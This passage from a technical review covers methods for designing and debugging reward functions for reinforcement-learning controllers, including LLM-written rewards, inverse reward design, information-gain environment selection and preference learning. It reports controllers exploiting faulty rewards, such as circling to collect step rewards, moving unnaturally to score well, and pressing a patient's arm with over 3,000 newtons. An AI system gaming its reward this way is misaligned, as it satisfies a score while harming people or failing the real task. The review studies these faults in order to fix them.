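In their example, a safe drive earns a car 10 points, staying parked earns 0 and a crash loses it 50. A controller that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time averages 4 points, more than the parked car. A person would probably rather leave the car parked. The person's ranking of these four options would then agree with the reward's ranking on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

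The trajectories in each pair need to start from the same distribution of states. Designers often add reward terms that speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best, and these terms can change the ranking of trajectories that start in different places. For the same reason, the fault-locating test should compare two trajectories with the same start.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners, who repeatedly chose between two reward functions for Hungry Thirsty. All participants could see a ranking of 12 trajectories that was described as a domain expert's. Guessing would pick the reward that trained better agents 50% of the time. Participants picked it 65% of the time without the coefficient, 93% with it, and 95% when they also saw a plot of the two rankings.

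The task was easier than debugging a real reward. Participants only had to choose a reward, not write one. The researchers had also computed the "expert" ranking from the true measure of success, which also determined which reward was better, so the coefficient nearly revealed the answer. A real expert would have to spend time on the ranking and might make mistakes.

The coefficient also depends on which trajectories the person ranks. Muslimani and colleagues warn that it can miss disagreements in other situations if the trajectories all come from similar ones. They used agents partly trained with different rewards to get varied behaviour. Environments found by search could add more variety, but they did not test this.

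### Language models that write and revise rewards

A growing number of systems use a large language model to write the reward function as code and revise it based on the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) introduces a benchmark called BIRD that reimplements 14 reward-design methods, most of which work this way. In a typical round, the model proposes several rewards, the system trains a controller with each, and the model uses feedback on the results to write new versions. In one round on a button-pressing task, eight rewards led to success rates from 0% to 89%.

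The methods differ in the feedback they give the model.

| Method | Feedback for the next revision |
|---|---|
| Eureka | Task score and the value of each reward term during training |
| CARD | The same, plus example trajectories |
| REvolve, original version | People's choices between videos, and their written criticism |
| RDA | Ratings and criticism from a vision-language model that looks at frames of a rollout |
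| Gran Turismo | Reward-term values, plus a language model's comparisons of described video clips and a person's comments |
| Text2Reward, interactive version | A person's written comments on videos |

BIRD does not describe any of the methods as searching for new test environments. The closest is DrEureka, which finds the range of each physical parameter, such as friction, over which a controller still succeeds. The language model then chooses ranges for varying these parameters at random in training. This broadens training, but only after the reward search has ended. LIMEN uses MAP-Elites, the archive algorithm that Fontaine and Nikolaidis used to find failures, but its archive stores reward programs together with the observations they use, not environments.

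CARD automates a version of the fault-locating test. It keeps successful and failed trajectories from earlier rounds and checks whether each new reward scores the successes higher. If it doesn't, CARD rejects the reward without training a controller. A designer could use the same check with trajectories from environments found by search. But a check that sorts trajectories only by task success cannot catch a reward that favours a clumsy or dangerous success.

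Such successes occurred in BIRD's own tests. Two of the researchers watched videos of the trained controllers and rated how naturally they moved. On walking and crawling tasks for a simulated humanoid, 9 of 67 learned controllers earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reference reward, and all 9 moved unnaturally. To check whether the learning algorithm was the cause, the researchers wrote two controllers by hand. These earned a similar reward by hopping backwards or rocking in place, so the reference reward was at fault. In another task, a robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

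There were only two raters, but the behaviour was extreme. A method that selects rewards by a benchmark score will keep any fault that the score does not penalise. Showing videos to a vision-language model only partly solves this, because some things, such as force, are hard to see.

### Feedback with a diagnosis

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) give the language model a more explicit diagnosis. After a short training run on the same task, the model receives its previous code, the success rate, the average reward and warnings generated by fixed rules. One warning appears when the average reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%. Like the fault-locating test, this rule treats a high score for bad behaviour as a sign of a faulty reward.

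In one case, the language model wrote a reward that gave 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles to collect it and completed the task only about 5% of the time. Many of Booth and colleagues' participants made the same mistake of rewarding a step that looked useful without considering how the reward would add up.

On a task where an agent has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal, rewards written in a single attempt led to a success rate of 58.3%. Revising the rewards up to three times raised it to 97.6%. But the revision prompt also included general advice about common mistakes, which was missing from the prompt for the single attempt.

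Wang and colleagues therefore ran a fairer comparison, in which both versions received the same advice and started from the same reward. Across three language models and two tasks, revision changed the success rate by between −5.6 and +15.7 percentage points, and none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With ten runs per combination, a moderate benefit could easily go undetected. Still, much of the original gain probably came from the advice rather than the feedback on the trained agent.

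The warnings can also do harm. On two running and hopping tasks, the simulator had no definition of success, so the recorded success rate was always zero. The warning about high reward and low success therefore appeared after every training run, and the language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward. Wang and colleagues replaced the rule that triggered this warning with one based on whether the reward was rising or falling. This stopped the false warnings but did not reliably improve the controllers.

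The short runs measure how well a controller performs its training task. Like the BIRD methods, this system does not search for environments where the new reward might cause problems.

### Goal misgeneralisation

A controller can also behave badly in a new environment even when its reward is correct and it earned nearly the maximum in training. This happens in goal misgeneralisation, where the controller pursues something that merely coincided with the rewarded goal in the training environments.

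Suppose the robot from the earlier example trains only in rooms where the person stands on the left. It could learn to avoid people, or it could learn to keep to the right. Both rules produce the same trajectories in these rooms, so the reward does not favour either one. If a person later stands on the right, a robot that learned the second rule will pass close to them.

The fault-locating test correctly finds no fault in the reward, since a path around the person would score higher. But neither more training in the same rooms nor a larger k will help, because the robot already avoids everyone it meets there. It needs training in rooms where the two rules lead to different paths.

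A designer can distinguish this from a lack of skill by changing one feature at a time. If moving the person does not change the robot's path, the robot is probably not responding to people. In Zhao and colleagues' trials, some models reached for familiar positions instead of the bowl. Those models had learned from demonstrations, so their failure is related to goal misgeneralisation under a correct reward but is not an example of it.

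### Retraining on found failures

When the reward is sound, a designer can add the environments found by a search to the training set, as Q-DEG does for vision-language-action models. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues, 2025) does this for a simulated ship trained with PPO. Falsification means searching for cases in which a system breaks stated rules, here the international rules for avoiding collisions at sea.

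Throughout training, a search algorithm varied the movements of a second ship until the learning ship broke a rule. The second ship also had to obey the rules. These encounters went into a pool of training scenarios, where new ones gradually replaced the oldest. The reward function, which already penalized breaking the rules, stayed the same. For comparison, other ships trained with the same reward on random encounters. The table shows results in 10,000 random test scenarios, averaged over ten training runs. The ranges cover three search algorithms.

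| Measure | Random training | Training on found failures |
|---|---|---|
| Obeyed the rules when they applied | 78.3% | 89.2% to 90.0% |
| Scenarios in which the rules applied | 21.0% | 33.1% to 37.6% |
| Broke a rule, all scenarios | 4.3% | 3.4% to 3.7% |
| Reached the goal | 75.1% | 44.3% to 46.7% |

Training on found failures roughly halved the share of encounters in which the ship broke a rule. But ships trained this way also got into more encounters where the rules applied, so the violation rate over all scenarios fell by less than one percentage point. They also reached their goal much less often.

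Some of this loss may come from the training settings, which Müller and colleagues had tuned for random training and reused for the other ships. The reward function may also need adjusting. In the random scenarios, the ships with random training earned more reward overall, even though they broke the rules more often. A designer who prefers the ships that broke fewer rules would therefore have to change how the reward function weighs the rules against reaching the goal.

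### Patching a controller's behaviour

In *Interactive Explanations*, Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021) repaired only the part of a controller that misbehaved. The controller had learned to play one level of a Super Mario Bros. clone and failed at three points in a new level, for example by running into enemies when there were coins overhead.

A user pauses the game just before the controller makes a mistake and can ask why it chose its action. The user then picks a better action, a goal such as killing the enemy, and the features of the situation that matter. The system trains for 5 to 30 seconds in a small environment that matches this description, then applies what it learned to all similar situations. The user's goal is the only reward during this training, and the controller's main reward stays the same, so the method in effect adds a local reward function.

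Twelve of 13 users with no expertise in reinforcement learning got the controller through the level. Fixing the three faults took 25 minutes on average. Only 8 could make all the changes they wanted. Patches with conflicting goals can interfere if they apply to similar situations, so each new patch needs the same retesting as a revised reward.

Arzate Cruz and Igarashi also tried to repair the faults by reward shaping, which adds terms to the reward to guide learning. They trained eight new controllers, each taking 3 to 7 hours. Two fixed none of the faults, and six fixed all but the collisions under coins. Patching did better in this comparison, but the tasks differed, because users could watch and correct each mistake while the researchers had to adjust a reward for the whole game.

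From these results, Arzate Cruz and Igarashi infer that a faulty reward caused two of the problems, and that the collisions under coins came from errors in the controller's learned model of how the game responds to its actions. Eight attempts are weak evidence that the learned model caused the collisions, because a ninth reward might have fixed them too. They could have tested this explanation more directly, without training another controller, by scoring a collision and a successful jump with the original reward.

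## Experiments that choose environments to help a designer revise a reward

Many of the faulty rewards in Booth and colleagues' study failed only in the hardest layouts of Hungry Thirsty, and seeing the agent in one of those layouts might have led the designers to revise them. With a real robot, nobody knows in advance which environments would expose the mistake. A program that chooses environments has to estimate what the designer wants, mainly from the reward the designer has already written.

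### A written reward as evidence about the true one

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue that a proxy reward is good evidence of what the designer wants only in the environments she had in mind while writing it. In their example, a designer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target across grass and dirt. She rewards speed and penalises grass, but doesn't mention lava because her maps contain none. A robot that optimises this reward as written may later drive into lava. A reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same trajectories on Alice's maps, so its omission is no evidence that lava is harmless.

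Inverse reward design means inferring the true reward from the proxy. It starts with a model of the designer:

P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true reward of the behaviour that the proxy produces)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and the behaviour is what the robot does in the designer's own environments. β stands for the designer's reliability. At β = 0, the designer picks a proxy at random, and at a very high β, the designer almost always picks one that leads to the best behaviour in those environments. Bayes' rule then reverses the direction:

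P(true reward | proxy) ∝ P(true reward) × exp(β × true reward of the behaviour that the proxy produces) / Z

Z is the sum of the same exponential over all the proxies the designer could have written. Without Z, a candidate reward that gives every trajectory a high score would seem to explain any proxy. Calculating Z exactly would require working out the robot's behaviour under every possible proxy, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it.

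The result is a range of plausible rewards, so the robot needs a rule for acting on them. Suppose the robot loses 1 point per step and a lava cell may be worth −10, 0 or +10 points, all equally likely. The direct path takes 5 steps and crosses one lava cell, while a detour around the lava takes 9 steps. On average, the direct path scores −5 and the detour −9, so a robot that maximises the average drives through the lava. In the worst case, the direct path scores −15 and the detour −9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot choose the path with the highest worst-case score.

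The researchers tested this in simulated grid worlds where lava covered 5% of the test map and none of the training map. Robots that reasoned this way entered lava less often than robots that took the proxy literally, even when they had no lava detector and saw each cell only as a list of 50 numbers. But no person designed a reward in these tests. The researchers drew the proxy at random in the simpler versions and set it themselves in the harder ones. The robots also planned their paths instead of using a learned controller.

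A cautious robot also misses opportunities, because it would avoid the unfamiliar cell even if the cell were worth +10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would solve this problem, but they left that to later work.

### Choosing the next environment

In Assisted Reward Design, the method of He and Dragan, each question to the designer is a new environment and each answer is a revised reward. They tested it on a simulated car that has to merge into the leftmost of three lanes. An environment is the starting position of two other cars and two traffic cones, which gives about 274,000 possibilities. The reward is a weighted sum of six features: speed, control effort, position relative to the target lane, closeness to other cars, closeness to obstacles, and distance beyond the edge of the road. The designer chooses the weights, and the method works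 as follows:

1. The designer writes a proxy reward for one or more initial environments.
2. The program keeps a belief about the true reward in the form of 500 candidate rewards. It weights each candidate by how probable the designer's proxy would be if that candidate were true, then draws 500 candidates in proportion to these weights. Implausible candidates disappear and plausible ones appear several times.
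3. The program draws 64 environments at random and works out how the car would drive in each under every candidate.
4. It proposes the environment where it expects the designer's answer to reduce its uncertainty most.
5. The designer revises the reward for this environment, and the program returns to step 2.

Step 4 measures uncertainty by entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each candidate. Entropy is 1 bit for two equally likely candidates and 0 when one is certain. The expected information gain of an environment is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the designer's answer. To simplify the calculation, the program treats each candidate in turn as true and assumes that the designer would write exactly that reward. He and Dragan found that this simplification worked well in practice.

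Steps 3 and 4 resemble keeping the most extreme of N random rollouts, except that the score is the information gain. He and Dragan suggest that a continuous search over the positions of the cars and cones could be more efficient.

### A worked example with two candidate rewards

Suppose the designer's true reward is

reward = −(seconds until the car has merged) − k × (seconds spent close to another car)

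and k is either 1 or 3, with equal probability. In dense traffic, every gap is equally tight, so waiting gains nothing. On a nearly empty road with one other car, waiting for that car to pass avoids all close contact.

| Environment | Manoeuvre | Score if k = 1 | Score if k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense traffic | Merge now: 4 s, 2 s close | −6 | −10 |
| Dense traffic | Merge later: 8 s, 2 s close | −10 | −14 |
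| Nearly empty road | Cut in: 4 s, 2 s close | −6 | −10 |
| Nearly empty road | Let the car pass: 8 s, 0 s close | −8 | −8 |

In dense traffic, both values of k make the car merge now. A designer who watches the car there sees the right behaviour with either value and is equally likely to write either one, so the designer's answer leaves the belief at 50% for each.

On the nearly empty road, the car cuts in if k = 1 and waits if k = 3. A designer who writes the wrong value loses 2 points of true reward. With β = 1.1, the model of the designer gives a probability of e^2.2 / (e^2.2 + 1), or 90%, for writing the right value. After either answer, the belief is 90% to 10% and the entropy is

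−0.9 × log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

The information gain is 1 − 0.47, or about 0.53 bits. Asking the designer again about the same road would add only about 0.21 bits on average, even if the designer's mistakes were independent, so the program would soon choose a different environment.

A tester looking for difficult environments would choose the dense traffic. The example also shows why the method tends to find failures without searching for them. If the two values of k are equally likely under the belief, a car that follows either one has a 50% chance of being wrong on the nearly empty road.

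### Revising for one environment or for all

He and Dragan let the designer revise the reward in joint mode, where it has to work in every environment so far, or in independent mode, where it only has to work in the new one. The idea of independent mode comes from *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), in which a designer writes a separate reward for each environment and an algorithm infers a common true reward from all of them.

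The robot from the previous section should take a detour around a person in a room but squeeze past a person in a narrow corridor. Without discounting, it does both only if its penalty k for being near a person is between 4/3 and 1.5. A designer in joint mode has to find a value in this range. In independent mode, the designer could write k = 2 for the room and k = 1 for the corridor. These two values do not contradict each other, because every k above 4/3 gives the same detour and every k below 1.5 gets the robot through the corridor. If the designer rarely makes mistakes, most of the belief ends up between 4/3 and 1.5, although the designer never wrote a value in that range.

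Joint mode can make the program overconfident because it treats each revised reward as independent of the earlier ones, although a designer usually changes only part of the previous version. The first environment therefore counts again in every round. In the merging example, if the designer chooses the wrong k for the nearly empty road and leaves it unchanged for three more rounds, the program counts one mistake as four independent answers, and its confidence in the wrong value rises from 90% to 99.98%.

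### Simulated designers

He and Dragan first replaced the designer with a program that knew the true reward and wrote noisy proxies for it. They compared environments chosen for information gain with random ones and with the most difficult ones. They defined difficulty as the sum of 1/distance over all the cars and cones, so scenes with many of them close to the robot's car counted as hardest.

The measure of success was regret, the true reward lost by acting on the inferred reward instead of the true one. Because some environments offer more reward than others, He and Dragan divided the loss by the difference between the best and worst possible outcomes. They measured regret in 500 environments that neither the program nor the designer had used, where the other cars tended to start closer to the robot's car. Over nine rounds, choosing environments by information gain led to lower regret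 than choosing random or difficult ones, in both joint and independent mode (p < 0.05).

The reward averaged over the belief also did better than the latest proxy alone, so part of the benefit comes from keeping and combining the designer's answers. This would help even if a person chose the environments.

He and Dragan also calculated the expected regret in each proposed environment and divided it by the average regret over the new environments. Environments chosen for information gain had the highest ratio, so they exposed mistakes with unusually high regret. One was a fairly empty road with two other cars, where the current reward caused a crash.

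These tests favour the method because the simulated designer chose proxies by the same formula that the program used to interpret them. They differed only in reliability, since the program assumed β = 1 while the simulated designer had β = 0.1 divided by the number of environments. In the merging example, dividing β by ten lowers the chance of a right answer from 90% to 55%. The method therefore tolerated a designer much less reliable than it assumed. Real designers may also make systematic mistakes, such as ranking each state by itself and forgetting that rewards add up. Asking more questions does not cancel out such a mistake, because it can recur in every environment.

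### The study with robotics experts

He and Dragan then recruited 14 robotics experts from their own institution. After ten minutes to learn the features, the experts designed rewards for the merging car over four rounds, with each of the three ways of choosing environments and from three random starts. The order of the three methods varied between experts so that practice would not favour one of them. He and Dragan count 36 individual reward designs, which matches four rounds × three methods × three starts. The evidence is much stronger if each expert wrote 36, for 504 designs in all, than if 36 is the total, which would mean fewer than three per expert on average.

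This study had no known true reward, so He and Dragan scored the resulting rewards with seven rules. A car broke a rule if it drove too fast or too slowly, steered or accelerated too hard, hit a vehicle, hit an obstacle, left the road or entered the wrong lane. The experts' reward functions did not include these rules. Rewards designed with information gain led to the fewest violations on average in the new environments. He and Dragan state that the advantage was statistically significant for the simulated designers, but do not say this for the experts.

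A lower violation score also does not necessarily mean safer driving. The score adds up violations over the ten time steps of a trajectory, so a car that drives slightly too fast throughout scores 10, while one that hits a cone in a single step scores 1.

The experts also watched the car drive in each proposed environment under the reward they had just written, and rated its behaviour on two seven-point scales. Environments chosen for information gain scored as more serious edge cases than those chosen for difficulty. But He and Dragan describe the combined score inconsistently. They say a lower score means better behaviour, yet they use the inverse of the score to show how much an environment is an edge case, which would give the highest values to the environments the car handled best. One of these statements is presumably a mistake.

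Experts from the same institution may have known what the study was meant to show, and may think about rewards more like the researchers do than other engineers would. But they are much closer to the intended users than the online participants in most experiments on understanding robots. The study also measured the rewards the experts produced, which none of those experiments did.

The comparison leaves out a simpler method, in which the expert looks through many random environments and picks the worst. The program needs about four minutes to propose one environment. In that time, an expert who can judge a short trajectory in ten seconds could look through 24 random ones. Picking the worst of those might work as well as the program, and would be a stronger baseline than one random environment per round.

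### Near-misses that broke no rule

The experts rated several environments among the most serious edge cases even though the car broke none of the seven rules in them. In three of the examples that He and Dragan show, the car narrowly avoided a collision. Tailgating, which most designers would want to prevent, doesn't break any of the rules either.

Information gain leads to such cases because it favours environments where plausible rewards disagree. Earlier answers have usually settled the obvious questions, such as whether the car should avoid crashing, but the remaining candidate rewards still differ on trade-offs, such as how close the car may pass to save time. In the worked example, cutting in on the nearly empty road is a near-miss under one candidate and the best manoeuvre under the other.

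A search that counted violations would score the two manoeuvres equally on this road, since neither breaks a rule. It would give a higher score to an environment where the car cannot avoid breaking a rule, even if every plausible reward leads to the same manoeuvre there and the designer has nothing to revise. Every search that needs a failure criterion has this weakness.

He and Dragan based this argument on selected examples and did not test violation counts as a way to choose environments. A graded rule could also catch many of the near-misses. For example, a search for the smallest distance to another car would find the closest passes. But the designer would have to think of that measure first, and of one for tailgating too.

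Information gain is similarly limited because it can only find disagreements between candidates built from the features the designer has supplied. If closeness to other cars were not among the six features, no candidate would penalise it, and every candidate would lead the car to cut in. The program never proposes a missing feature itself, but the designer might notice the problem while watching a trajectory, and the method lets the designer add features. The program then reuses all the earlier proxies to infer the new feature's weight together with the others.

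### What changes with learned controllers

In these experiments, the program plans the car's trajectory for every reward instead of using a learned controller. It plans in a simplified driving model where it can calculate how a small change in steering affects the score. Because the model is simple, the computer can also plan hundreds of trajectories at once, at about 158 per second, compared with 2.6 per second when planning one at a time.

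Each proposal requires solving 32,000 planning problems (500 candidates × 64 environments). This takes about four minutes in batches and would take about three and a half hours one at a time. With reinforcement learning, the program would have to train 500 controllers, one per candidate, even if each controller worked in every environment. At the 3 to 7 hours per controller that Arzate Cruz and Igarashi needed for their video game, this would take 62 to 146 days on one machine. The program could reuse the controllers for several rounds, because resampling mostly copies existing candidates, but adding a feature would require training new ones.

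He and Dragan say that using reinforcement learning directly inside the inference is intractable, and they leave open how to combine the two efficiently. Systems that use a language model to write rewards face a milder version of the same problem. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) notes that each evaluation takes a lot of computation in two such systems, Eureka and RDA. *EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) reduces this computation for robot navigation by screening rewards in three stages. The first uses simple formulas and small datasets, the second uses short rollouts, and only the third trains a full controller.

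Screening of this kind may not work well for choosing environments. The program can discard a bad reward using a rough estimate of its quality, but to find an environment where two rewards lead to different behaviour, it has to predict what each controller would do there, including any quirks.

Learned controllers also make the designer's answers harder to interpret. If the training is at fault but the designer responds by raising a penalty, the program receives false evidence about the true reward. The designer would therefore need to run the previous section's test for locating the fault before each revision. Two controllers may also differ only because of chance in training. Zhou and colleagues suspected this was the reason for their imitation learner's leftward bias. To tell these chance differences from differences caused by the rewards, the program would have to train several controllers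 for each candidate reward.

### Demonstrations in chosen environments

Instead of writing a reward, a person can also demonstrate the right behaviour, and inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from the demonstrations. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024) choose the environments in which the person gives these demonstrations.

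In one example, a person walks through a maze to the nearest of three goals while avoiding lava. In a fixed maze, the person goes to the same goal every time, so an algorithm never learns about the other two, no matter how many demonstrations it gets. When the program moved the walls between rounds, demonstrations in three mazes were enough to locate all three goals and most of the lava.

Kleine Buening and colleagues choose environments by regret and not by entropy. For each environment, they take the controller that does best on average under the current belief, then calculate how much reward it is expected to lose compared with a controller that knows the true reward. The program picks the environment where this loss is largest:

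choose the environment that maximises [the smallest expected loss that any one controller can achieve]

In the merging example, a car that always cuts in on the nearly empty road loses 2 points if k = 3 and nothing if k = 1, so its expected loss is 1 point. In dense traffic, merging now is best for both values of k, so the expected loss is zero. Regret and information gain agree here, but they differ when a wrong choice loses many points. Suppose it loses 6 points in one environment and 20 in another. With β = 1.1, the designer's answer is almost certain to be right in both, so the information gains are nearly the same, 0.985 bits and almost exactly 1 bit. The expected losses are 3 and 10 points. A designer who has time for only one question should ask about the second environment, which only the regret method ranks clearly higher.

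Regret also tends to rule out impossible environments, because when every controller fails, none does worse than the best. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that if the largest expected loss reaches zero, the average reward under the belief leads to optimal behaviour in every environment in the set. The guarantee doesn't cover environments outside the set, and it depends on the belief being right.

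They report that choosing environments reduced the number of demonstrations needed and made the inferred reward perform better in changed environments. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead uses expected information gain to decide which full demonstrations to request.

Demonstrations suit tasks that a person can perform but cannot easily describe as a formula. They are less practical for a hard-to-steer robot hand with many joints, or for a car in a near-collision. They also do not directly show what is wrong with an existing reward. A designer could compare the weights inferred from demonstrations with those in the written reward, but a difference may come from clumsy demonstrations rather than a bad reward.

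### Comparing trajectories in chosen environments

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), the closest recent successor, requires even less from people. It shows a person two trajectories in the same environment and asks which is better. The program keeps a probability distribution over reward weights, samples several very different candidates from it, and generates the best trajectory for each. It then picks the pair of trajectories whose comparison should yield the most information. Each answer constrains the weights as a demonstration does in Lee and colleagues' model of the viewer, with the preferred trajectory replacing the robot's path and the rejected one replacing the path the viewer expected. The constraint is soft because people sometimes choose the worse trajectory by mistake.

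CRED chooses the environment using Bayesian optimisation. A surrogate model learns from the environments tried so far and gives each untried one a predicted information gain μ and an uncertainty σ. CRED next tries the environment with the highest μ + κσ, where a larger κ leads to more exploration. He and Dragan's program instead picks the best of 64 random environments, without learning from the ones it has scored.

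Tung and colleagues tested this with ten simulated users in each of three tasks. In one, a simulated spacecraft lands in winds of different strengths, and the program trains a controller with PPO for each candidate reward. Training a controller goes further than He and Dragan's use of a planner, but a single number describes the environment and the reward has only two features. The other two tasks, carrying a cup across a cluttered table and delivering food through streets, use planning algorithms.

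The simulations tested whether choosing environments helps by comparing CRED with a version that generated trajectories in the same way but drew its environments at random, using as many as CRED's optimiser evaluated. This version learned the reward less well than CRED in all three tasks. However, a cruder method, which showed random trajectories in random environments, was competitive with CRED in street navigation.

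Tung and colleagues had 25 people each compare six pairs of trajectories per task and method. They told participants what to prefer, such as keeping the cup away from electronics, so the true reward was known. The table gives medians. Accuracy is the correlation between the inferred and true rewards, where 1 is perfect.

| Measure | CRED | Random trajectories and environments | Current reward estimate, fixed environment |
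|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, table | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Accuracy, streets | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Ease of choosing (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Mental workload | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

CRED was significantly more accurate than both alternatives in the street task. In the tabletop task, its lead over random trajectories was not significant, despite the large difference in medians. Tung and colleagues suggest this may be because a few participants didn't follow the instructions. The human study also can't separate the effects of the environments and the trajectories, because neither alternative used CRED's trajectories in random environments. Neither task involved a learned controller.

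Tung, Hayes and Roncone (2025) presented an earlier version of the method in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*. They already described training one controller per sampled reward as time-consuming, and suggested training the controllers in parallel or using meta-learning, which means training a system to adapt quickly to a new reward.

### The missing combination

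No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to combine a reward that a person writes, environments chosen to expose its faults, and controllers retrained after each revision. CRED chooses environments and trains controllers in one task, but its users write no reward. The systems based on language models do not search for environments, and Müller and colleagues do not revise the reward. Their approach resembles earlier work on automatic braking and cruise control.

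A designer could try a rough version of the combination with five candidate rewards instead of 500. The five would all seem reasonable but differ, for example, in their penalties for being close to an obstacle, and the designer would train a controller with each. Running all five controllers in 3,000 random environments takes 15,000 rollouts, which is practical in a fast simulator. The designer then looks at the environments where the five trajectories differ most and decides which trajectory is right. This is close to what Zhou and colleagues proposed for comparing two versions of a controller, and it needs neither a failure criterion nor a model of the designer. However, all five rewards may lack the same term, and with one training run per reward, some of the differences would come from chance. The designer could check for chance differences by training two controllers with each reward.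 A difference that also appears between two controllers with the same reward is probably not caused by the reward.
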